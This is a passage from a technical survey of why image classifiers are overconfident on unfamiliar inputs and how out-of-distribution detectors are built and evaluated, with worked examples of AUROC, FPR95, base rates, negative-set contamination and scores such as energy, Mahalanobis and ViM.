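Researchers can also start with a real image and remove what makes it recognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) does this while keeping the classifier's answer unchanged, and uses CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of images, as a stand-in for human viewers. At the strongest setting, the original classifier was still right on every image, but CLIP's accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet, where guessing would give 10%. Random noise of the same strength left CLIP with 61% on ImageNet, so the alterations did more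 than add noise. On CIFAR-10, however, random noise could lower CLIP's accuracy more than the alterations did. At one weaker setting, CLIP scored 17% on the noisy images and 66% on the altered ones.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the training data is built into a large class of networks. Their theorem covers networks whose units use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. The argument has four steps:

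1. As long as the same units are active, every operation in the network is a weighted sum plus a constant. The logit for class k is then vₖ · x + cₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights, one for each pixel, and cₖ is a constant.
2. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many combinations of active units. Together they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each convex, with its own weights and constants.
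3. Take an image x and multiply all its pixels by a growing factor a. The points ax form a ray from the origin, the black image. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so the ray crosses only a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one forever.
4. In that last region, the logit for class k is a(vₖ · x) + cₖ. The class with the largest vₖ · x gains on all the others at a constant rate.

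If k is that class, its softmax probability is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−a(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + cⱼ − cₖ))

where the sum is over the other classes. Every exponential shrinks to zero as a grows, so the confidence tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The only other exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the fastest growth, and these make up a negligible share of all directions.

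For example, if there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5a, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5a)), which is 0.62 at a = 1, 0.92 at a = 5 and 0.99 at a = 10. The confidence rises even though the image has not become more like either class. Dividing the logits by a fixed "temperature" of 10, a common way to reduce overconfidence, slows the rise but does not prevent it, because the confidence still reaches 0.99 at a = 100.

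More elaborate measures of uncertainty have a related problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves, under similar assumptions, that other measures, including ones that combine several ReLU networks, also settle to fixed values far from the data.

### Pixel values have limits

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values can't exceed 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To see whether the same effect occurs within the valid range, they multiplied uniform noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then set every value above 1 to 1, which made the images valid again. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the MNIST-sized images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-sized ones.

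(These images no longer resemble the original noise. A factor of 1.5 turns about a third of the pixels pure white, and a factor of 8.1 puts 88% of the colour values at their maximum.)

The theorem explains why a network's confidence is a poor measure of how closely an image resembles its training data, though it can't be used to predict the confidence on a particular valid image. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear within the valid pixel range, and ordinary training does little to control the slopes of the pieces where there are no training images. The limit on pixel values caps the logits, but many networks become very confident before inputs reach it. The theorem applies in full to inputs with no natural limit, such as some sensor readings.

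Many newer networks use other functions instead of ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network used GELU, a smooth function that is close to ReLU for large inputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other.

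Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by a large factor. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their experiments with small networks, the outputs levelled off as predicted.

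Bounded logits can still give high confidence, since a logit gap of 5 between two classes is enough for 99% confidence. ViT-B/16 has layer normalisation throughout, and it was the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three classifiers to fool.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to be unsure about noise. They add a second term to the usual loss:

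average cross-entropy on training images + λ E[maxₖ log p(k | z)]

where z is a noise image of the kind described earlier and λ sets the weight of the new term. That term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. With λ = 1, half the images in each training batch are noise.

A stronger version replaces each z with the worst image nearby. It allows every pixel to change by up to 0.3 and takes 40 gradient steps towards higher confidence before computing the loss. The table gives average confidence after each kind of training. "Searched noise" is noise that Hein and colleagues altered in the same way for the test, with 200 steps:

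| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test digits | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Searched noise | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
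| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Searched noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Both versions removed the overconfidence on random noise with little loss of accuracy. The error rate on MNIST rose from 0.51% to 0.74% with plain noise and to 0.66% with the worst nearby noise. On CIFAR-10, training on the worst nearby noise lowered the error rate slightly. Training on plain noise, though, gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 against a search for nearby inputs that made the network overconfident. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same thing on MNIST, where a network trained on Gaussian noise no longer made errors on it, but one gradient step away from the noise fooled it again.

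The benefit also fades as the unfamiliar images become more like the training data. Confidence fell by almost two thirds on clothing but barely changed on letters, and there was no improvement on CIFAR-100 photographs of objects outside the classifier's classes. Letters have the same kinds of stroke as digits, so a network can easily learn to tell both from blurred static without learning to tell letters from digits.

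The theorem still holds for the retrained networks, which have the same architecture. On MNIST, the scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which takes the input far outside the range of real images. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. For house numbers, the networks still gave over 95% confidence to about half of the scaled images after their values were returned to the valid range. The noise images in the table were found by the same kind of search as the training images, so the low figures don't show that the networks would resist evolved patterns or images from a trained generator.

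In *TIE*, Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) give the classifier an extra "garbage" class, which at first contains only Gaussian noise. After each pass through the training data, they train a generator against the current classifier and add the generated images about which it is most uncertain to the garbage class. With only the original noise, an MNIST classifier put 23.4% of clothing images and 31.7% of house numbers in the garbage class. With the added images, the figures were 89.5% and 99.1%. But the test images are ordinary ones from other datasets, which are easier to reject than images found by a new search for inputs that fool the finished network.

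### Networks that respond only near their training data

Radial-basis networks avoid the problem by design. Instead of weighted sums of pixels, their logits depend on distance from the training images x₁ to xₙ:

zₖ(x) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here the wₖᵢ are learned weights and γ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades. Far from all of them, every exponential is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training image, each of the K probabilities is within ε of 1/K whenever

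r² ≥ (1/γ) log(W / log(1 + Kε))

where W is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. For ten digits with W = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is 6.8. Beyond it, every digit has a probability between 9% and 11%.

But a good digit can also be that far away. Changing 47 pixels from black to white moves an image by more than 6.8, and shifting a thin 1 sideways can easily change more pixels than that. Goodfellow and colleagues' radial-basis network made no errors on noise, but its average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6%. They also tried deeper versions that might have generalised better, but those with enough resistance to small adversarial changes had high error rates even on the training set. Applying the same idea to a network's features instead of the image's pixels would help only if unfamiliar images also had unfamiliar features.

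### Average and worst cases

Uniform noise is a fair sample of all possible pixel grids, so testing a classifier on it shows how the classifier behaves across a vast range of inputs, though cameras and scanners hardly ever produce such images. Low confidence on noise is a reasonable minimum requirement, and a classifier that fails it has a flaw in how it computes confidence. The test result is of little use for predicting how often the classifier will fail in use.

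Images found by search show the worst case, which matters most when someone can choose the input. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a security system that accepts a pattern of static as a face. A classifier can pass a large noise test and still fail a search, because the search needs to find only one image that gets a confident label. If none of 10,000 uniform noise images gets a confident label, then by the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of all grids could still get one. At MNIST's image size, that is about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ grids.

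Tests on noise and searched noise can't replace tests on images that a digit reader might plausibly receive by mistake. Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 46% on noise, 100% on searched noise and 82% on letters. The figure for letters is the relevant one for a scanner that sometimes picks up a line of text.

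## Setting up a test of out-of-distribution detection

A digit reader that sometimes receives letters needs a way to refuse them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a detector score, and the system accepts the input if the score is on the familiar side of a threshold. Testing a detector takes five steps:

1. Say which inputs the detector should reject.
2. Collect examples of them, the negative set, and check that none belongs to one of the classifier's classes.
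3. Hold back some data. The final test needs in-distribution images that played no part in training or in setting the threshold, and at least one negative set that played no part in building the detector.
4. Choose the threshold on in-distribution images alone, for example so that it accepts 95% of them.
5. Report several measures for each negative set separately.

The first step is to choose between two aims, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call new-class detection and failure detection. In new-class detection, the detector should reject only images whose correct label is not on the classifier's list. In failure detection, it should reject every image that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier reads a blurred 7 as a 1, the detector should accept the image in new-class detection but reject it in failure detection. The choice of aim can change which detector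 performs better. On ImageNet, the largest logit was slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures, because it scored misclassified ordinary photographs as more familiar.

The threshold in the fourth step should come from held-out images, because a network often scores its training images as more in-distribution than new ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of training digits may therefore reject more than 5% of new digits. With 10,000 held-out digits, the share accepted is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points.

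The 50,000 recovered MNIST digits provide a useful check because a detector should be unable to tell them from the standard ones. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports that its detector could not tell the two sets apart, though it easily told the same digits from clothing. A detector that did separate the two sets would be responding to something irrelevant, such as a small difference in image processing.

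### Negative sets for MNIST

The table lists common negative sets for MNIST, roughly from the least to the most similar:

| Negative set | Contents | What acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Independent random pixels | The detector accepts images with no structure at all |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small grey pictures of clothing | It accepts shapes and shading unlike any handwriting |
| Other scripts | Japanese characters (KMNIST), 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), or foreign digits | It accepts almost any arrangement of pen strokes |
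| Letters | Printed A to J (notMNIST) or handwritten A to Z (EMNIST) | It accepts characters that share strokes with digits |
| Held-out digits | For example 5 to 9, for a classifier trained on 0 to 4 | It responds to how an image was made more than to what it shows |

As in the confidence tests, the type of noise matters. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) draws each pixel from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clips it to the range from 0 to 1 so that a detector can't recognize the noise by its impossible pixel values.

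Images of clothing are not much harder to reject than noise, because digits are mostly black background while a shirt fills much of the grid. Even a detector that measured only total brightness could do fairly well. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues call the pairing of MNIST with Fashion-MNIST saturated in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The test can reveal a poor detector, but passing it is little evidence that a detector is good.

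Handwritten letters are much harder to detect, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) notes that most detectors do worse on them than on its other negative sets. A perfect score is not desirable, because a handwritten O may be identical to a 0. An evaluator can leave such letters out or report the results letter by letter. Digits from other scripts raise the same problem. The Arabic-Indic five looks much like a 0, and the one looks like a 1. A digit reader should reject the five, because 0 would be the wrong answer, but accepting the one as a 1 does no harm.

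Images of held-out digits come from the same writers, forms and scanners as the training images, so they differ only in shape. The test requires training a new classifier without the held-out digits.

Researchers do not agree on which sets are near and which are far. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists notMNIST as near and KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as far, but Fashion-MNIST is among the sets with a similar style in the MNIST tests described at the start. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that no measure of nearness is independent of the model.

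They also trained a GAN to generate near sets of images that resemble the training images on a perceptual measure but cause an ensemble of classifiers to disagree. Detectors nearly always did worse on these images than on the standard negative sets, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The images generated for ImageNet were jumbles of patches from real objects, and a deployed classifier would seldom receive such images.

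### Computing AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that a detector gives 20 digits and 5 letters the following scores, where a higher score means more familiar:

- Digits: 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 30
- Letters: 85, 68, 62, 40, 20

AUROC is the chance that a random digit scores higher than a random letter. The 20 digits and 5 letters make 100 pairs. The letter that scored 85 is below 12 of the digits, and the other letters are below 17, 18, 19 and 20 of them. The digit therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.86. (A tie would count as half.) The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots the share of digits accepted against the share of letters accepted as the threshold moves through all its values, and the area under it equals the same number.

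FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. In this example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 digits, so the threshold is 60. Three of the five letters score above the threshold, so the FPR95 is 60%. Accepted letters count as false positives because the positive class is usually the in-distribution one.

A change in one score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the digit that scored 60 had scored 69 instead, the threshold would rise to 65, and the letter that scored 62 would fall below it. FPR95 would drop from 60% to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.86 to 0.88. The effect on AUROC is smaller because it averages over all the digits, while FPR95 depends on the least familiar ones.

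Some papers use scores that are higher for unfamiliar inputs. If the test expects familiar inputs to score higher, forgetting to reverse these scores would turn an AUROC of 0.86 into 0.14, so a value far below 0.5 often means there is a mistake in the test.

Five letters are far too few to estimate FPR95 reliably. For n OOD images, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n), not counting any error in the threshold. This bound is 22 percentage points for 5 letters and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000.

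AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so a classifier can have a good AUROC and still be too confident on out-of-distribution inputs. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), an MNIST classifier trained on assorted outlier images had a good AUROC on handwritten letters, but its average confidence on them was still 87.9%, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary classifier.

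### Base rates

Suppose that a digit classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are letters, and that its detector has the FPR95 of 60% from the example. The detector rejects 40 of the letters, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 digits, or 495. Only 40 of its 535 rejections, about 7.5%, are correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d is the share of those that the detector rejects, and f is the share of normal inputs that it rejects. Evaluators often use equal numbers of normal and OOD images, as the paper on early-layer outputs does. With 5,000 of each, the same detector would raise 2,250 alarms and 2,000 of them would be right, or 89%. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases, because neither depends on the mix.

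Plain accuracy is also a poor guide when letters are rare. The detector makes the right decision on 94.5% of the 10,000 inputs, while a system that accepted everything would be right on 99%. Yet the detector lowers the share of letters among accepted inputs, though only from 1% to 0.63%.

Even if the detector rejected all 100 letters, only 17% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 40 letters, it could reject at most 40 digits, or 0.4% of them, for half of its alarms to be right. An evaluator who expects OOD inputs to be rare should therefore also report results at thresholds that accept 99% or 99.9% of normal images, along with the number of alarms at the expected base rate. The best threshold depends on whether it is worse to have someone check an alarm or to misread a letter as a digit.

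### Tuning on the negative set

Many detectors have constants to set, and some learn to separate normal images from examples of OOD ones. If the same negative set supplies both the examples and the final score, the result can be far too optimistic. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a test called OD-test that uses three datasets:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on the source dataset.
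2. Set the detector's threshold and other constants to separate held-out source images from one negative set.
3. Measure accuracy on new source images and a different negative set, in equal numbers.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

An ordinary two-class network shows why the third dataset matters. Trained to separate source images from a negative set, it was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Each method was run on 308 combinations of datasets, including MNIST with clothing, printed letters and noise. One simple detector, which checks how well a network can reconstruct an image, was nearly perfect when MNIST was the source but much worse on varied photographs. Even the best detector averaged below 80% on the larger photographs, so success with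 digits is weak evidence that a detector will work on other images.

### Detectors that recognise a dataset

Holding back individual images from a negative set does not stop a detector from scoring well by recognising the dataset it was tuned on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this inflates reported performance. They fitted each detector twice, once with other images from the same negative set as the test images and once with only different negative sets, and tested both versions on the same images. The inflation is the first version's AUROC minus the second's.

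They ran this comparison on 11 networks trained on ImageNet, with five negative sets, and on six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, with six negative sets. The table gives average AUROC in per cent:

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 13 weights on summaries of the distances to the classes | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
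| One weight for each of the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting a weight for every feature appears to add 9.8 points, but the gain falls to 2.5 points on a new negative set. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1 points.

This depended less on the number of weights than on whether the detector's input showed which class an image was close to. When Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights with a network of up to 540,000 parameters, performance on new negative sets hardly changed. They then gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. The inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorted distances, and on CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8.

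For example, suppose that most images in a set of letters are round and lie closer to the 0s than to any other digit. If a detector's input shows which distance belongs to the 0s, the detector can learn to reject images near them. This rule works on other letters from the same set but not on trousers, which may look more like 1s. Sorting the distances keeps the detector from learning this rule, because the input no longer shows which distance belongs to which digit.

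Lee and Kang also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear detector:

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the displacement from the average normal image to the average image of the negative set under test, in a feature space rescaled by the normal images' covariance. θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other negative sets. If all the sets lie in the same direction from the normal images, θ is zero and there is no inflation. The formula gives the gap in standard deviations of the detector score, which one can convert to AUROC. On ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

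The common practice of choosing a single constant on the OpenOOD benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate the result on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Choosing it on the negative set under test inflated the result by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

### Tuning without OOD data

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tune a detector without a negative set by treating some of the training classes as unknown. For MNIST, one could train a classifier on eight digits and set the detector's constants so that it rejects the other two. The method repeats this with different random choices of classes, picks the constants that work best on average, and uses them with the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

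Compared with tuning on Gaussian noise or on training images with small adversarial changes, tuning on held-out classes helped most for detectors with several constants. For a detector with seven constants and a CIFAR-100 classifier, tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 52% against MNIST digits, barely better than guessing, while tuning on held-out classes gave 79%. For detectors with a single constant, no method was consistently best.

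Tuning on OpenOOD's validation images was sometimes still better. For the seven-constant detector on ImageNet, tuning on held-out classes gave a slightly higher AUROC on near sets (78.1% against 76.8%) but a lower one on far sets (91.9% against 95.3%). Using held-out classes also takes a lot of compute, since each split of the classes requires training a network, and Mondal and colleagues used 50 splits for CIFAR-10 alone.

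Lee and Kang tried the same approach on CIFAR-100. It performed worse than their detector with no constants, and the chosen value varied by a factor of ten between splits. For now, a detector with no constants, or with one constant chosen on a separate validation set, seems safer than one with many.

### Known objects in the negative set

Large negative sets often contain objects from the classifier's training classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. After leaving out unclear images, it found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. Sometimes the labels overlap, as with the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. In other cases an object from an ImageNet class happens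 to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife.

Negative images that contain known objects make a good detector score badly. If they make up 57% of a negative set, and a detector accepts 95% of them and rejects every true OOD image, its measured FPR95 is still 54%. A weaker classifier may score better. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a strong network recognised a pole beside a desert road, and its high confidence counted against it, while a weaker network missed the pole, and its low confidence counted in its favour.

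NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is a cleaner set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its creators inspected every image themselves. They also made simple synthetic images, such as imitations of a faulty camera's output, to test for specific weaknesses. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble with these, particularly some that did well on natural photographs, so an evaluator should keep the easy negative sets as well as the hard ones.

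An evaluator can also mislabel a whole known class as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the OOD class, although the classifier and the detector had both trained on memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326 because it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the models without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Using the digits 5 to 9 as the negative set for an MNIST classifier trained on all ten digits would be the same mistake.

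Balachandran proposes a check for data leakage that doesn't require retraining the classifier. If a simple model that sees the labels can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, but every detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the training data. In controlled tests, the check found 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

### Changes of style that count as novelty

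Out-of-distribution images from another source usually differ in style as well as content, so a detector can score well by detecting differences in camera or background. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from. They removed classes that overlapped with ImageNet's or were easily confused with them, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

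Most of the recent improvement over softmax confidence disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Three newer detectors had AUROCs 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points higher than softmax confidence on an older negative set from a different source, but the differences on ImageNet-OOD were 0.7, 0 and −0.3 points. The newer detectors also reacted more than softmax confidence to harmless changes. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich. Two of the newer detectors had ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the OOD images, but they ranked the zoomed version above only about 61%.

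In another test, the detectors had to accept sketches of known objects and reject photographs of unknown ones. All nine had an AUROC below 50%, so they tended to rate the sketches as more out-of-distribution than the photographs. Softmax confidence had the highest AUROC, at 46%, and the lowest was 26%.

Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no distribution, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 for any negative set. The AUROC was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors marked blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. An evaluator can use this check to find negative sets that a detector could reject using simple image statistics alone.

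For MNIST, the test should also include readable digits in another style, such as blurred digits or the American mail digits mentioned earlier. If the aim is to detect new classes, rejecting these digits counts as an error.

### OOD images inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set, which removes most of the difference in source between OOD and in-distribution images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label from the ImageNet-1k classes. Two trained annotators examined each of these, using a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and examples of classes it might be confused with. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept only unanimous decisions.

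They identified 655 images as OOD and gave each a specific label. One showed a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contained an object from ImageNet's classes, and the remaining 980 were too unclear to judge.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the classifiers they used. The table gives the result of the best detector for each set and measure:

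| Negative set | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The share of OOD images accepted is 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. The small number of images adds an uncertainty of less than 4 percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference. Changing the classifier hardly helped, and the best of the eight tested reached 64.4%.

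The images are hard partly because people had already checked each one and accepted it as a member of an ImageNet class, so the set consists of objects that are easily mistaken for members of those classes. More than half show something closely related to the original label, such as a different breed of dog. The results therefore describe difficult cases rather than typical unfamiliar photographs.

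Knowing the names of the unlisted objects makes the task much easier. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written class names, and used a language model to list about 20 similar but unlisted things for each ImageNet class. The best FPR95 was about 51% with these names and 6% with the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the set.

The validation set also provides a real base rate, because the 655 images make up about 1.3% of those with a clear answer. At the 95% threshold, EVA02-L and its best detector would reject about 230 of the 655, along with about 2,420 of the 48,365 normal images, so only about 9% of the rejections would be correct.

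## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's outputs and features

Post-hoc detectors try to identify unfamiliar inputs from numbers that a trained classifier already computes, without changing the classifier. Some compute a score from the logits, and others from the features that the final layer turns into logits. Each score below is higher for more familiar inputs, unless the text says otherwise.

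### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is another name for softmax confidence:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

A digit classifier should be less sure about a letter than about a digit, because a letter matches none of the ten classes well. But the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so a letter can produce low logits for all ten digits and still get a confident label. The maximum logit, maxₖ zₖ, keeps that level. So does the energy,

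E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

where the temperature T is usually 1. At that temperature, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Unfamiliar images should have higher energy, so the detector score is −E(x).

The table applies the three scores to an untidy 4 and to a letter T:

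| | Untidy 4 | Letter T |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10 for "4", 9 for "9", 0 for the rest | 5 for "7", 0 for the rest |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.1% | 94.3% |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 |
| Negative energy | 10.31 | 5.06 |

MSP ranks the letter as more familiar than the untidy 4, because the classifier favours a single digit for the letter but splits its probability between 4 and 9 for the untidy 4. The other two scores rank the 4 as more familiar, because its highest logits are well above the letter's.

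One equation connects all three:

log MSP(x) = maxₖ zₖ + E(x)

The negative energy therefore exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP, which is at most log 10, or about 2.3, for ten classes. The two scores can rank two images differently only if the images' maximum logits are within 2.3 of each other. For example, an image with a logit of 9 for every digit has a maximum logit of 9 and a negative energy of 11.3. It ranks below the untidy 4 by maximum logit but above it by negative energy.

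*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports an example in which a network's confidence was 1.0 on an in-distribution image and 0.99 on a photo of a house number, which was outside its classes. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

Whether familiar images usually have lower energy depends on the network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that training with cross-entropy loss helps lower the energy of the training images. However, the loss stays the same if all the logits for an image rise by the same amount, so it does not directly fix their overall level. That level is partly a by-product of the network's design and training, which may be why the maximum logit and the energy work much better with some networks than others.

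### Scores from the features

Ten logits summarise several hundred features, so two images can have the same logits and very different features. The Mahalanobis detector looks for unusual features. It needs the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training set and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. The score of an image with features f is

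−min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean, after rescaling each direction by how much the training features vary in it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of 16.

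Two later versions of the Mahalanobis score are common in current benchmarks. Mahalanobis++ first rescales every feature vector to length 1. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, so that unusual properties unrelated to any class affect the score less.

The method assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that real features may not fit these assumptions. If the features of the 7s formed a ring, for example, the class mean would lie in the empty middle, and the detector would rate an image with features there as perfectly familiar.

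The nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption. It stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by the negative distance from its features to the kth nearest stored ones. An image whose features lie in the middle of the ring is far from all the stored ones, so it gets a low score. The disadvantage is the amount of computation, since a simple version for MNIST would compare each new image with 60,000 others.

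Yahiaoui and colleagues divide each class's training images into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster. Their simplest score counts how many of a new image's values fall outside a cluster's ranges, using the cluster of the predicted class that gives the lowest count. Less familiar images get higher scores. The monitored quantities come from several layers, which could help when the last layer has discarded a difference that earlier layers still contain.

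### Combining features and logits

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, observed that some unfamiliar images are easy to detect from the features and hard to detect from the logits, while for others it is the other way round. Their method, virtual-logit matching, turns unusual features into an extra logit. Bitterwolf and colleagues set out the calculation:

1. Shift the features so that the constant terms in the final layer disappear.
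2. Find the directions in which the shifted training features are largest overall. These directions span the principal space.
3. For each image, compute the residual r(x), the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the principal space.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α, which is the average maximum logit on the training images divided by their average residual.
5. Add αr(x) to the list of logits and apply the softmax. The probability of this extra logit is the OOD score, so a higher value means a less familiar image.

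The extra logit's probability divided by the total probability of the real classes is exp(αr(x) + E(x)), so ViM ranks images by their energy plus a scaled residual.

Suppose α is 5 and the untidy 4 has a residual of 2. Its extra logit is 10, and its probability of being OOD is 42%. If the letter T has a residual of 3, its probability is over 99.9%, and ViM separates the two images more clearly than energy does. But if the letter's residual is only 0.5, its probability is 7%, and ViM rates the letter as more familiar than the digit, even though energy alone ranks them correctly. Adding the residual helps only if unfamiliar images have features outside the principal space.

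### Results from 2026

The tests on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of OOD images found inside ImageNet's own validation set, include all of these scores except Yahiaoui and colleagues' count. Rozumnyi and colleagues applied them to a standard ResNet-50 and to EVA02-L, a large network with much more pretraining:

| Detector | ResNet-50: FPR95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | EVA02-L: FPR95 | EVA02-L: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
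| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 71.5% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 61.5% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
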